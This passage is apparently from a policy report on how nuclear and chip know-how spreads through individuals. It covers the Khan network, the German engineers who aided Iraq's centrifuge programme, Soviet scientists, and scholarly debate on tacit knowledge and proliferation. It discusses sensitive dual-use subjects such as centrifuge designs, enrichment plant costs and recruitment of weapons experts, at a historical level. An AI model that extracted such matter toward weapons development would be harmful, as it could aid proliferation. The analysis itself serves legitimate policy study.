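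Only a rule of this last kind deals directly with what happened at FDO, because it would have required the company to get permission before giving a Pakistani citizen the German centrifuge documents. But URENCO's rule on approving outsiders had already failed because nobody reported Khan. A law with criminal penalties might have made FDO more careful, but it would still have depended on the company to report itself.

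By 1997 such controls would have applied, on paper, to the technical advice the network was giving Iran and to the training it arranged for Libyans in Spain. They would have been hard to enforce, because a conversation in a Dubai hotel involves no shipment to inspect.

### How well the rules work now

Fitzpatrick called the first three years of Resolution 1540 "feeble, to the point of negligence". Reporting has improved since then. By March 2026, 185 countries had sent in a first report on their controls and 157 had named an official contact, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). But the reports do not prove that countries enforce those controls, and the resolution has no inspectors to check.

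In March 2026, the committee that oversees UN Security Council Resolution 1540 had no chair, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled. Russia wants the experts kept under strict control, while the United States complains that one country's objections have kept them away from regional meetings. The committee published its first technical guide to export controls only recently, more than twenty years after the resolution was adopted. A full review is due by December 2027.

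Countries in South-East Asia, where the network made many of Libya's parts, have been slow to pass export control laws. Six of ASEAN's eleven members have done so, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Malaysia is one of the six, but its law dates from 2010, six years after the police published their report on Tahir.

Transfers of know-how are the hardest to measure. The University of Liège's *Report on the implementation of the new EU dual-use Regulation* notes that the EU's customs figures on sensitive exports cover only goods, so they leave out technology that people pass on by other means. Licence applications can fill some of the gap, but an engineer who intends to break the rules is unlikely to apply for a licence.

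## Other engineers who took sensitive know-how abroad, 1987–2025

Before the 1991 Gulf War, three German engineers sold what they knew to Iraq's government, a more ordinary arrangement than Khan's. They visited Baghdad for a few days or weeks at a time and went back to Germany, whereas Khan took his knowledge home to Pakistan and ran the programme that used it.

### Three Germans in Baghdad

Walter Busse, Bruno Stemmler and Karl-Heinz Schaab had all worked at MAN New Technology, a German firm that made centrifuges for URENCO's German partner. Between them they had years of practice in work that Khan had mostly read about at FDO. Busse had run the production of metal rotors, a job Gernot Zippe had recruited him for. Stemmler, a physical chemist, had directed MAN's first separation laboratory until he lost the post in 1972. Schaab was a technician who had built and assembled a newer type of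 rotor, and the head of Iraq's programme thought him "very good with his hands". The fullest account of what the three men did is exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a case study that Albright's institute published in 2003 after interviewing Stemmler and several of the Iraqis.

All three wanted money, and two of them also had a grudge. Busse had retired, and a former colleague said he was working as a consultant to keep his son from losing his house. Stemmler thought MAN had underpaid him for his discoveries and failed to appreciate his talents. Schaab said he had left MAN in 1982 because his superiors kept his name off valuable patents. He then founded a small firm with his wife, but it had to rely partly on simple mechanical work that he considered beneath his staff.

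In July 1987 Iraq secretly bought half of H+H Metalform, a German machine-tool company short of money. The following spring Busse happened to phone the company about a job in Brazil, and its co-owner, Dietrich Hinze, hired him and took him to Baghdad. Busse recommended Stemmler, and Stemmler brought in Schaab. An Iraqi centrifuge expert later told exportcontrols.info that the recruitment method was to "feel your way, test his credibility and knowledge, and build up confidence". Schaab's first Iraqi contract, worth about 500,000 marks, was for armour plating for cars, although he already knew that his customers were interested in centrifuges.

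Iraq had started its centrifuge programme in 1987 with an old, unclassified design by Jesse Beams. Its engineers had trouble making the parts and running the test machines, and they knew that better designs existed. But senior Iraqis said that without this practice, the drawings they got from Stemmler "might have looked strange".

At Frankfurt airport in August 1988, Stemmler opened a blue bag and showed Busse the papers he was taking to Baghdad, a stack 20 to 30 centimetres thick. The stack included drawings of the G-1 and the G-2, the German centrifuges whose documents Khan had translated in 1974. Hinze got nervous and asked for a seat in another part of the plane. Over dinner in Baghdad, Hinze asked whether this wasn't dangerous, and Stemmler replied, "I can do with my know-how what I want to do."

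During the same visit, Stemmler heard that something was wrong with an Iraqi test stand as he walked up to it, and he fixed a vacuum fault. Iraq then switched to a Zippe-type machine. In September 1989 Schaab and Hinze signed an agreement to supply parts and test equipment. Schaab had objected that the schedule was impossible, but the head of the programme, shaking with fright, told him that his superiors would "cut off my head" if he did not sign. According to exportcontrols.info, a former MAN scientist who read the agreement said the Iraqis could not have worked out the equipment list by themselves.

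The help was uneven. Some of Busse's knowledge was out of date, and Schaab delivered late. In April 1990 Schaab spent three evenings in a laboratory near Baghdad putting a machine together with the Iraqis. The vacuum was too poor for the machine to reach full speed, and somebody switched it off so abruptly that the rotor broke down.

Iraq ran single centrifuges for many months in 1990, three years after starting work on them. Iran, which also started in 1987, took more than ten years to get that far. Iran's tiny staff explains some of the difference, but Iraq also had helpers who had built and run centrifuges and came in person to show how it was done.

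Albright's institute believes Iraq would probably have had plants making enough uranium for several bombs a year by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. That seems too fast for a country that had tested only single machines. Inspectors thought the team was close to building a centrifuge and running it with confidence by early 1991, and Pakistan's experience suggests that a reliable plant was still several years away.

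### How the Germans came to light

Colleagues at MAN knew by September 1988 that Busse and Stemmler were helping "some Arab country". One of them, who had looked up to Busse, phoned and told him not to come to his workshop again. In July 1989 the police detained Stemmler, Busse and Hinze, questioned them for a day and released them, and the work continued. That autumn Schaab sold the Iraqis drawings of an advanced supercritical URENCO machine for 100,000 marks. Stemmler had supplied the drawings but thought a new seller would get a better price. In September 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait and the UN embargo, Schaab was in Singapore arranging to send Iraq more equipment.

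The men had many excuses. Stemmler said that when he started, Iraq was a friend of the West and wanted only reactor fuel. He also said his help did not matter because Iraq would never manage to build a plant. Michael Rietz, who defended both Schaab and Hinze, thought the time to stop was at the very beginning. "Once the train leaves the station," he said, "it is hard to get off." But in a paper for the Institute for Science and International Security, he wrote that his clients' companies had saved Iraq research and development costs.

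The full story came out only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995 and Iraq revealed much more about its programme. Stemmler and Busse had died by then. Prosecutors charged Schaab with treason in 1999, and exportcontrols.info reports that the court sentenced him to five years. He went free because his 15 months in a Brazilian jail counted triple. The judges considered the drawings very valuable to Iraq, but not enough on their own to build a centrifuge that could make weapons-grade uranium.

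### Danilenko and the diamonds

Vyacheslav Danilenko is the best-documented case of a former Soviet weapons scientist who worked in a country suspected of wanting a bomb. According to Gorwitz's *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, he spent almost thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, one of the main Soviet weapons laboratories, where he studied the kind of explosion that sets off a nuclear bomb. Similar explosions can turn graphite into tiny diamonds for industrial polishing. In 1995, short of money, he offered the Iranian embassy his skill in making these diamonds.

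The man who replied, Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, headed Iran's Physics Research Center, which was then in charge of secret nuclear work, according to a page published by the United States Institute of Peace. Danilenko told RFE/RL that he had only lectured on diamonds, that he was a "computer dummy" who knew nothing about nuclear physics, and that Iran would never have let him leave so easily if he had known its secrets. Albright called the diamond story "preposterous" because Shahmoradi had no obvious reason to hire a diamond maker. Albright also pointed out that Danilenko might face arrest in Russia if he admitted to anything more.

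It is unclear how much Iran already knew about such explosions when Danilenko arrived in 1996, but it did have people who could make use of him. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that until the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work on a bomb. The agency, which calls Danilenko only a "foreign expert", was cautious about his influence, saying that Iran "could have benefitted" from him and that reports of an explosives experiment in 2003 were consistent with his publications. But the Iranians could have read those publications without hiring him. If he taught them more than that, they had learned enough to carry on after he left in 2001.

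### A visit to bin Laden

In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood had headed the centrifuge project until Khan replaced him in 1976, and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed was a specialist in nuclear fuel. Both knew a good deal about nuclear materials, but neither was a bomb designer. They went out of religious conviction. Mahmood ran an Islamic charity that worked in Afghanistan, and he reportedly believed that Pakistan's bomb belonged to the whole Muslim world.

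Al-Qaeda had no enrichment plant, no industry and hardly any engineers, so it could not have used even a perfect set of Khan's drawings. Pakistan detained the two men that autumn and later released them without trial. The meeting alarmed officials in Washington but, as far as anyone knows, had no other result.

States that want a bomb have tended to avoid volunteers like Mahmood. According to exportcontrols.info, ideologues are a security risk, and money has usually worked better.

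### The exodus that did not happen

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would leave for hostile states in large numbers. The scientists had reasons to go. Residents of the closed nuclear cities had once enjoyed free housing and better food than most of the country, but Tikhonov (2001) found in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* that more than 62% of employees there earned less than $50 a month. Among the experts, 58% had second jobs. In 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70 killed himself. According to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, he could no longer bear that his staff had gone unpaid for more than five months.

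Tikhonov surveyed five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber questioned more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes.

| Respondents | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in nuclear cities (Tikhonov) | Would like to work outside Russia | 14% |
| The same | Would move "any place at all" | 6% |
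| Staff of missile enterprises (Tikhonov) | Would like to emigrate | 25% |
| The same | Would work in another country's military complex | 21% |
| Scientists at 20 institutes (Ball and Gerber) | Would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea | 21% |
| Those with Western grants | The same | 12% |
| Those without | The same | 25% |

(Half of Ball and Gerber's respondents had grants, so the last two figures should average about 18%. One of the three is probably slightly off.)

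These answers are a poor guide to what people did. A scientist can say he would consider a job in Syria without meaning to take one, and one who is angry about his pay may say yes to make a point. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, the nuclear ministry also kept Ball and Gerber out of its institutes, so they missed the people governments worried about most. They did find that scientists with experience of weapons research were no more or less willing to go than those without it.

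Hardly any Soviet weapons scientists are known to have gone to work for countries such as North Korea. Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal, who wrote the introduction to Tikhonov's survey, knew of only one attempt by a large group. In 1992, missile experts from the city of Miass boarded a plane in Moscow for Pyongyang but were taken off at the last minute. Many other Soviet scientists emigrated to the West.

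### Paying scientists to stay

The main Western response was to pay weapons scientists to do civilian research. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in 1992, and it began work in Moscow in 1994. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) reports that ISTC had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects involving about 74,000 participants. That is less than $12,000 per participant over almost twenty years. ISTC's *Fact Sheet* now puts total funding at more than $1.6 billion.

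The American Energy Department ran a similar programme to draw scientists away from weapons work, and claimed to have engaged more than 16,770 of them. But when auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, looked at a sample of 6,450 scientists, they found that more than half had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, according to Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group. Officials at ten weapons institutes told the auditors that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, according to FEDweek. At those institutes, the programme may therefore have drawn people into weapons work or kept them there.

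Funding an institute also did not give donors control over its other work. According to the National Academies, the auditors had warned in 1995 that ISTC's scientists might still be spending part of their time on weapons. The Lincoln Daily News (2011) reported that in 2008 Congress discovered some institutes receiving American money were also working on Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. After a review, the Energy Department cancelled two projects at one institute and decided to phase out more than 50 others, according to GAO.

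Ball nevertheless concluded that "the programs work", because scientists with Western grants were half as likely to consider working in a hostile state. She may be right, but the programme she was assessing had paid for her survey, and scientists who won Western grants may already have been more attached to the West. The bigger problem is that scientists without grants stayed away from those states too. The programmes were still cheap insurance at that price in the 1990s, when nobody could know how things would turn out. According to The Moscow Times, Russia's government came to regard ISTC as obsolete as the country's economy recovered. ISTC says it moved to Kazakhstan in 2015.

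### Did anyone want to hire them?

Carrigan's simpler explanation is that few states were recruiting. She found that successful nuclear weapons programmes almost never gave foreigners a significant part of the work. These programmes sent their own people abroad to learn, often under cover of a civilian energy programme, and then brought them home.

Carrigan's main example is South Africa, which posted young scientists to foreign laboratories in the 1960s, partly under an American scheme to spread peaceful nuclear technology. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Waldo Stumpf, who also later ran the board, had worked on a German reactor programme. She sees the same pattern in Britain, France and China in the 1950s and later in Pakistan, India, Iraq and Iran.

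A government has good reason to prefer its own citizens, who are easier to watch, have families at home and will still be there in twenty years. Khan fits this pattern better than the Germans do, although he had gone to Europe on his own initiative.

Carrigan's rule has exceptions. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on refugees from Europe, and captured Germans and Austrians contributed a lot to the Soviet centrifuge. Iraq is also an exception. The rule covers programmes that made significant progress towards a bomb without building one, and Carrigan lists Iraq among the countries that trained their own people abroad, but its centrifuge work also relied heavily on the three Germans.

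If she is right, governments focused on scientists leaving when the greater risk was foreigners coming to learn. The West paid Russian scientists to stay at home, but there was little monitoring of who came to train. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

### Two cases from the chip industry

Making advanced chips, like making centrifuges, requires both rare skills and equipment that governments restrict. Chip engineers also change jobs openly, which makes it easier to see what one person can do for a new employer.

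Liang Mong-song was a senior research director at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He left in 2009, reportedly after missing a promotion, and by 2011 he was working for Samsung in South Korea. Samsung already had modern factories, the best machines on the market and thousands of engineers. By early 2015 it was mass-producing a new generation of chips, slightly ahead of TSMC. TSMC sued, and in August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of the year, but the ruling came too late to make much difference.

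In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which was several years behind both companies. It caught up quickly for a while. In a resignation letter that leaked in 2020 (he stayed), Liang wrote that he and a team of more than 2,000 engineers had advanced five generations in about three years. After that, SMIC needed machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which it could not buy. Liang's experience helped it get more out of its older machines but could not make up for the lack of EUV machines.

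Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China. Each costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, and ASML took nearly two decades to perfect them, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. In December 2025, Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* reported that a team of former ASML engineers, working under false names in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, had finished building a prototype early that year. Money probably helped attract them, since China had been offering large signing bonuses to chip experts abroad.

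The effort they joined involved thousands of engineers in a network of firms and state institutes coordinated by Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, according to Asia Times. Ground News' summary, *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, says about 100 recent graduates worked on copying parts, using components salvaged from old machines. At the end of 2025 the prototype produced EUV light but had not made a chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

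If they are right, China will have needed about eleven years from the start of its push in 2019, compared with ASML's nearly twenty. The former ASML staff helped shorten the work, as did the salvaged parts and the knowledge that ASML had already made the machine work. Meanwhile, China has kept buying ASML's less advanced machines and accounted for roughly 16% of the company's sales in the first half of 2026, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

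### How rare are damaging carriers?

Former Soviet scientists who gave serious help to a foreign bomb programme seem to have been extremely rare. ISTC's 74,000 participants are a rough stand-in for the people governments were worried about, although many had probably never worked on weapons. If half of them had worked on weapons, and if Danilenko, the only one identified by name, was one of ten who gave such help, the rate was about one in 3,700.

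However, the number who could do the most harm was much smaller than 37,000. Dennis writes that even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 weapons designers with fully developed judgement. If the Soviet Union had a similar number, losing two or three of them could have mattered more than losing a thousand others.

URENCO's record is far worse. Khan, Stemmler, Busse and Schaab all took secrets from its contractors, and Pakistan's P-4 centrifuge suggests there may have been a fifth person. It is uncertain how many people had access to those secrets in the 1970s and 1980s, but if it was around 4,000, one in a thousand is known to have taken them. These men lived in rich countries, and none was close to starvation. They had a customer who wanted their knowledge and would pay for it, which most Soviet scientists apparently lacked.

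Both estimates count only people who were caught or exposed, and exposure depended heavily on luck. Schaab's role became fully known because Iraq lost a war and an insider defected. Pikayev and Wolfsthal wrote in 2001 that they had no concrete evidence of individual scientists leaving for such countries, but by then Danilenko had been working in Iran for about five years. They also warned that an expert could now advise a foreign programme from home by phone or computer, which would be very hard to detect.

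Inspections put some limit on how many cases could still be hidden. Inspectors who studied Iraq's programme closely after 1991 found the Germans, and those who studied Libya's after 2003 found Khan's suppliers, but neither investigation is known to have uncovered a group of Soviet bomb designers. If many people who took know-how abroad remain unknown, they must have gone somewhere inspectors have seen less of, such as North Korea.

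The true number of people who took sensitive know-how abroad could still be several times the known number. Even then, they would be very rare among the Soviet scientists, but the known cases at URENCO were enough to give two countries its centrifuge designs.

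## Research since 1995 on whether imported know-how speeds a weapons programme

Pakistan built an enrichment plant with the help of copied designs, while Libya bought drawings of a better machine but never enriched any uranium. Since 1995 a few sociologists, physicists and political scientists have tried to work out how much foreign know-how usually helps. They disagree partly because they make different comparisons. A country can get a bomb sooner than it would have without help and still take longer than the country it copied.

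### What bomb designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi, whose definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge have become standard, published their main study in 1995, and MacKenzie reprinted it almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They wanted to know whether the world could ever "uninvent" nuclear weapons. This would be possible only if building a bomb takes practised skill as well as documents, because the ability could then disappear once the people who have it retire and die.

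Their first evidence is the history of Los Alamos, the American wartime bomb laboratory. By April 1943 the theory was advanced enough for a physicist to summarise it for new recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought assembling a bomb would be easy once somebody had produced the material for it. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

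MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's yield came within 25% of it. They relied on what they called judgment where the programs fell short. One designer tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and found he couldn't. A newcomer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

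Some of these people had a reason to exaggerate. Governments were discussing a nuclear test ban, which most of the designers opposed, and they could argue against it by saying that judgment needs testing to stay sharp. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this, but add that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge. A bigger difficulty is that nearly all the designers had worked on very refined weapons, which leave little room for error, whereas a country building its first bomb would accept a much cruder one.

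The interviews also give some idea of how skill decays. The United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Several interviewees recalled that staff came to trust their computer programs more during the pause, especially after some senior people had left. Designers still knew how to build a bomb, but they had become overconfident. When testing resumed, an underground test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile.

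### What Klaus Fuchs gave two countries

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, passed on bomb design secrets roughly as Khan passed on centrifuge secrets. He worked at Los Alamos with the British mission and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Nobody on the Soviet team had worked on the American project, so they had his documents but no contact with the people who had done the work.

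The Soviet Union needed four years to turn the documents into a bomb. When Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, and he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that the documents had not much reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He may have been protecting his team's reputation. But the Soviets knew from Fuchs and from what the Americans had published that the design worked, so they did not have to pursue as many alternatives.

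Britain had Fuchs himself and other veterans of its mission to Los Alamos, which had numbered more than twenty. They had left their records there but wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs had an outstanding memory and had also kept some papers. The British hoped this would spare them most of the work. In 1944 they had planned a post-war atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them were working on the weapon. Each veteran had seen only part of the work at Los Alamos, and they often knew what a component should be like but not how to make it. The British also thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb, so they changed the design instead of copying it exactly.

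The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates.

| Country | Start of work to first atomic test | Years | Known help with the bomb from an earlier programme | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | None | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | Fuchs's documents | 4 |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 | Fuchs and other Los Alamos veterans | 5 |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | None | 8 |
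| China | about 1955–1964 | 9 | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind | 3 |

MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that every later programme took longer than the American one, which would be surprising if a bomb were easy to copy. But the dates do not show that personal contact was decisive. Britain, which had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents, though Britain also spent less and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. France took no longer than Britain, apparently without copying anyone's design. All of these countries also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, usually a much larger job than designing the bomb, so it is hard to tell from the total times how long the design took.

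The last column fits the argument worst, because three of the four later countries moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge probably matters more for building a country's first atomic bomb than for moving on to a hydrogen bomb.

### Two failures at Livermore

In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. With the right clearances, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few had ever designed a bomb. The core was about forty people from Berkeley, half of them recent physics PhDs.

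Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. A hydrogen bomb test the next year produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and Livermore had no success until March 1955.

Dennis treats the failure of Livermore's first two devices as an excellent example of competent people failing for lack of tacit knowledge. It is fairly weak evidence, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos and used an untried material in both devices. We can infer little from this about how a team would have done if it had followed the proven design. Foreign programmes, which had much less access to American papers, all seem to have succeeded with their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their argument.

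Livermore later ran an experiment that points the other way. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But they only had to design it on paper, and most of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes came from making things. Quite possibly a crude bomb takes little tacit knowledge to design and a lot to build.

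### A delay of unknown length

Dennis reviewed the published histories for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013. He argues that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", meaning that it delays a weapons programme but doesn't stop it, and thinks other governments can use the extra time for diplomacy or sanctions.

This is a sensible reading of the cases, but Dennis does not estimate how long the delay lasts, and the value of a policy of delay depends on that. A country can also get much of the skill it needs elsewhere. Dennis mentions that many American physicists of the 1930s had learned to solder, read circuit diagrams and find faults by building their own radios as a hobby. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that people can learn some of the relevant skills in nuclear power stations and ordinary weapons factories. The delay should therefore be longest in countries with little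 industry.

He goes too far when he writes that China's gift to Pakistan in 1982 of a bomb design and enough HEU for two bombs had minimal effect on the speed of the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn to build a bomb. That is plausible for the design, which MacKenzie and Spinardi also report took Pakistan several years to master. They quote an American official who said that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". But receiving enriched uranium saves a country years of enriching its own, whatever its engineers know about centrifuges.

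Equipment seems to replace skill only in part. Despite all its purchases, Iraq had produced at least five bomb designs by 1991 without settling on one. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that its greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

### Fourteen transfers

Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, studies many countries in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010). He finds that countries that receive "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with enriching uranium, extracting plutonium or designing weapons, are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. According to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), Kroenig's book records at least 14 such transfers between 1958 and 2002.

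Kroenig's method has an advantage over national histories because it compares countries that got help with countries that did not. But 14 countries is a small sample, and not a random one. Governments that ask for help with enrichment usually want a bomb more than others do, so they might be more likely to get one even if the help were useless. Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues that the countries that seek help are often the least able to use it. If so, the comparison could make useful help look worthless. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which bias is larger.

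A correlation can also overstate the effect of outside help. If Kroenig's 14 transfers include Khan's sales to North Korea, as the closing date suggests, then North Korea counts as a recipient that got the bomb. But its first test used plutonium from its own reactor, produced without Khan's help.

China supports Kroenig's argument better. Before 1960 the Soviet Union gave China design data for a uranium separation plant, supplied a reactor and trained thousands of Chinese engineers, and China's first bomb used uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise how much the Chinese weapon designers had to do alone, but their account leaves little doubt that Soviet help mattered. Years of training and plant design from a friendly government help a lot more than crates of used parts from a smuggler, and counting each as one transfer hides that difference.

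Countries can also learn a good deal without any sensitive transfer. *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Henry Sokolski, includes a study by Susan Voss, formerly of Los Alamos, of how much useful technology and training a country gains from a civilian nuclear power programme. This fits Carrigan's finding that most successful weapons programmes sent their own people abroad to learn.

### Twenty countries and their centrifuges

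Kemp thinks this argument matters less than it used to, because most countries no longer need outside help. He told MIT News that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. In his view, the technological barrier to building centrifuges slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

Reports of Kemp's 2014 paper differ on how many countries succeeded. The paper's abstract mentions twenty countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, writing on the website LobeLog, gives 13 of twenty. The figures would agree if one country had two successful programmes, making 14 successes in 13 countries. Either way, the share is about two thirds.

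*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, quotes Kemp as saying that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014 the plant might have cost as little as $20 million. Union Carbide's lower estimate from 1960 was $13 million, or roughly $100 million in 2014 prices. Libya agreed to pay Khan's network at least that much but got no enriched uranium.

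There are several reasons to be careful with Kemp's conclusion that the basic centrifuge is within reach of nearly all states:

- Countries that start a centrifuge programme usually have some reason to think they can finish it. Sweden and Italy are on his list. Their success says little about poorer countries that never tried.
- Developing a centrifuge is not the same as running a plant, as Japan's breakdowns showed.
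- "Independent" development may still have involved foreign know-how. Zippe's report had been in circulation since about 1960, so later engineers could at least learn that a simple machine worked, and a good deal about how.
- He cites once-secret government studies in support. If they include the 1960 study by the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, it supports him only partly, because its authors expected the least industrialised countries to need foreign help.

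Kemp's best reply is that the Union Carbide study is more than fifty years old. The basic centrifuge has not changed since the 1960s, while ordinary workshops have improved enormously. His argument is probably right for countries with a reasonable amount of industry, which now include much of the developing world. It is less convincing for a country like Libya, and Kemp makes an exception for it and possibly for Iraq, where he thinks the state could not run a research programme.

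### Did Khan slow his customers down?

Montgomery goes further than Kemp and argues that Khan's help harmed the weapons programmes that received it. He first wrote about breaking up networks like Khan's in 2005. In his 2025 essay, he treats Khan's network as the case where imported technology should have helped most, and concludes that the spread of its centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation.

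Kemp bases part of his argument on the centrifuge design Khan stole, which URENCO had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete, and nobody who had worked on the design was available to explain the choices behind it. Pakistan gave up a simpler centrifuge to build Khan's, and Kemp estimates that this delayed its programme by several years. Iran and Libya inherited the same difficulties.

Buying from Khan also exposed his customers' programmes. Because they used the same parts, an intelligence service that had learned to recognise one country's orders could recognise another's. The Americans and British had tracked the BBC China's cargo from the factory. Montgomery adds that knowledge of the design later helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges, including with the Stuxnet computer worm. Exposure also made it possible to negotiate while the programmes were still small.

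The evidence from Libya supports his argument on both points, but the evidence from Iran has supported it less over time. Khan could have slowed Iran down only if it had a faster alternative. Pakistan had Mahmood's project, but Iran seems to have had no simpler centrifuge project to abandon. Iran also eventually mastered the difficult machine, and its plants were still enriching uranium when Israel and the United States bombed them in 2025.

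Whether Khan sped up North Korea's programme depends on whether one measures the date of its first test or the size of its stockpile. Montgomery is right that Khan did not speed up the first test, and that an order for aluminium tubes revealed the enrichment programme because of the tubes' dimensions. But he accepts that Khan's P-2 design has contributed to the size of the stockpile. That is a large concession, because North Korea's neighbours have good reason to care how many bombs it has as well as when it got the first one.

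Montgomery says the intelligence about the tubes could have constrained North Korea if governments had handled it better. But governments often handle such intelligence badly. In his introduction to *Moving Beyond Pretense*, Sokolski writes that the United States was slow to use what it knew about Khan and acted very late on North Korea's enrichment. Western governments also knew about Pakistan's plant but did not stop it. Relying on black-market parts made Khan's customers easier to watch, but only Libya gave up its programme, and only partly because it had been exposed.

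There is good evidence that Khan's help made his customers more visible, but not that Iran or North Korea would have built centrifuges faster without him. Montgomery expects a similar pattern with 3D printing. Files for printing centrifuge parts would be easy to copy, but using them well would still take skill and special machines. Orders for the metal powders could also reveal a buyer.

### Why the same drawings led to different results

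Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), and Braut-Hegghammer, in *Unclear Physics* (2016), look to management to explain how weapons programmes fare. Hymans blames rulers who interfere with their scientists' work, while Braut-Hegghammer applies her argument about weak states to Iraq and Libya. Montgomery cites both, along with statistical work by Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks, as evidence that regimes built on personal loyalty to one leader seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often. Military regimes are an exception.

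This would explain why Libya made less progress than Iran with drawings from the same source. Libya's drawings were if anything more complete, but Gaddafi kept reorganising the agencies that were supposed to use them. Pakistan's programme under General Zia also looks badly managed, with two laboratories that barely communicated. It succeeded anyway, perhaps because Zia let Khan run his laboratory without interference.

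North Korea is a serious problem for the theory. Few regimes depend more on one family, yet the country has built both plutonium and uranium programmes under sanctions. The Kims may interfere less with their weapons scientists than with everyone else, but outsiders have little way of knowing. Hindsight is another problem, since it is easy to call a programme badly managed once it has failed.

Still, these studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Kemp also regards management as the hard part, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found that Los Alamos needed a large and complicated organisation as well as talented individuals. Good management and an organisation of that kind are difficult to buy from someone like Khan.

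### People, parts or motives

If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, governments should pay more attention to experienced people. Dennis argues that intelligence agencies misread Iraq partly because they did not understand how skilled its staff were. They expected Iraq to start from the point other countries had reached, but it revived an enrichment method that the United States had used during the Second World War. He suggests trying to interrupt the learning itself but leaves the methods to others. He also mentions the scholar Steven Flank's idea that foreign aid for agriculture might once have drawn India's nuclear researchers towards peaceful work. Dennis does not endorse this idea, and other historians think those researchers wanted a bomb from the start.

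Kroenig's findings suggest pressuring governments that supply enrichment plants or bomb designs, while Montgomery's suggest watching parts and materials. On Montgomery's account, export controls are useful even when buyers get around them, because evasion leaves evidence. But he warns that banning an item may reveal its value or encourage countries to make their own, as Pakistan did with inverters.

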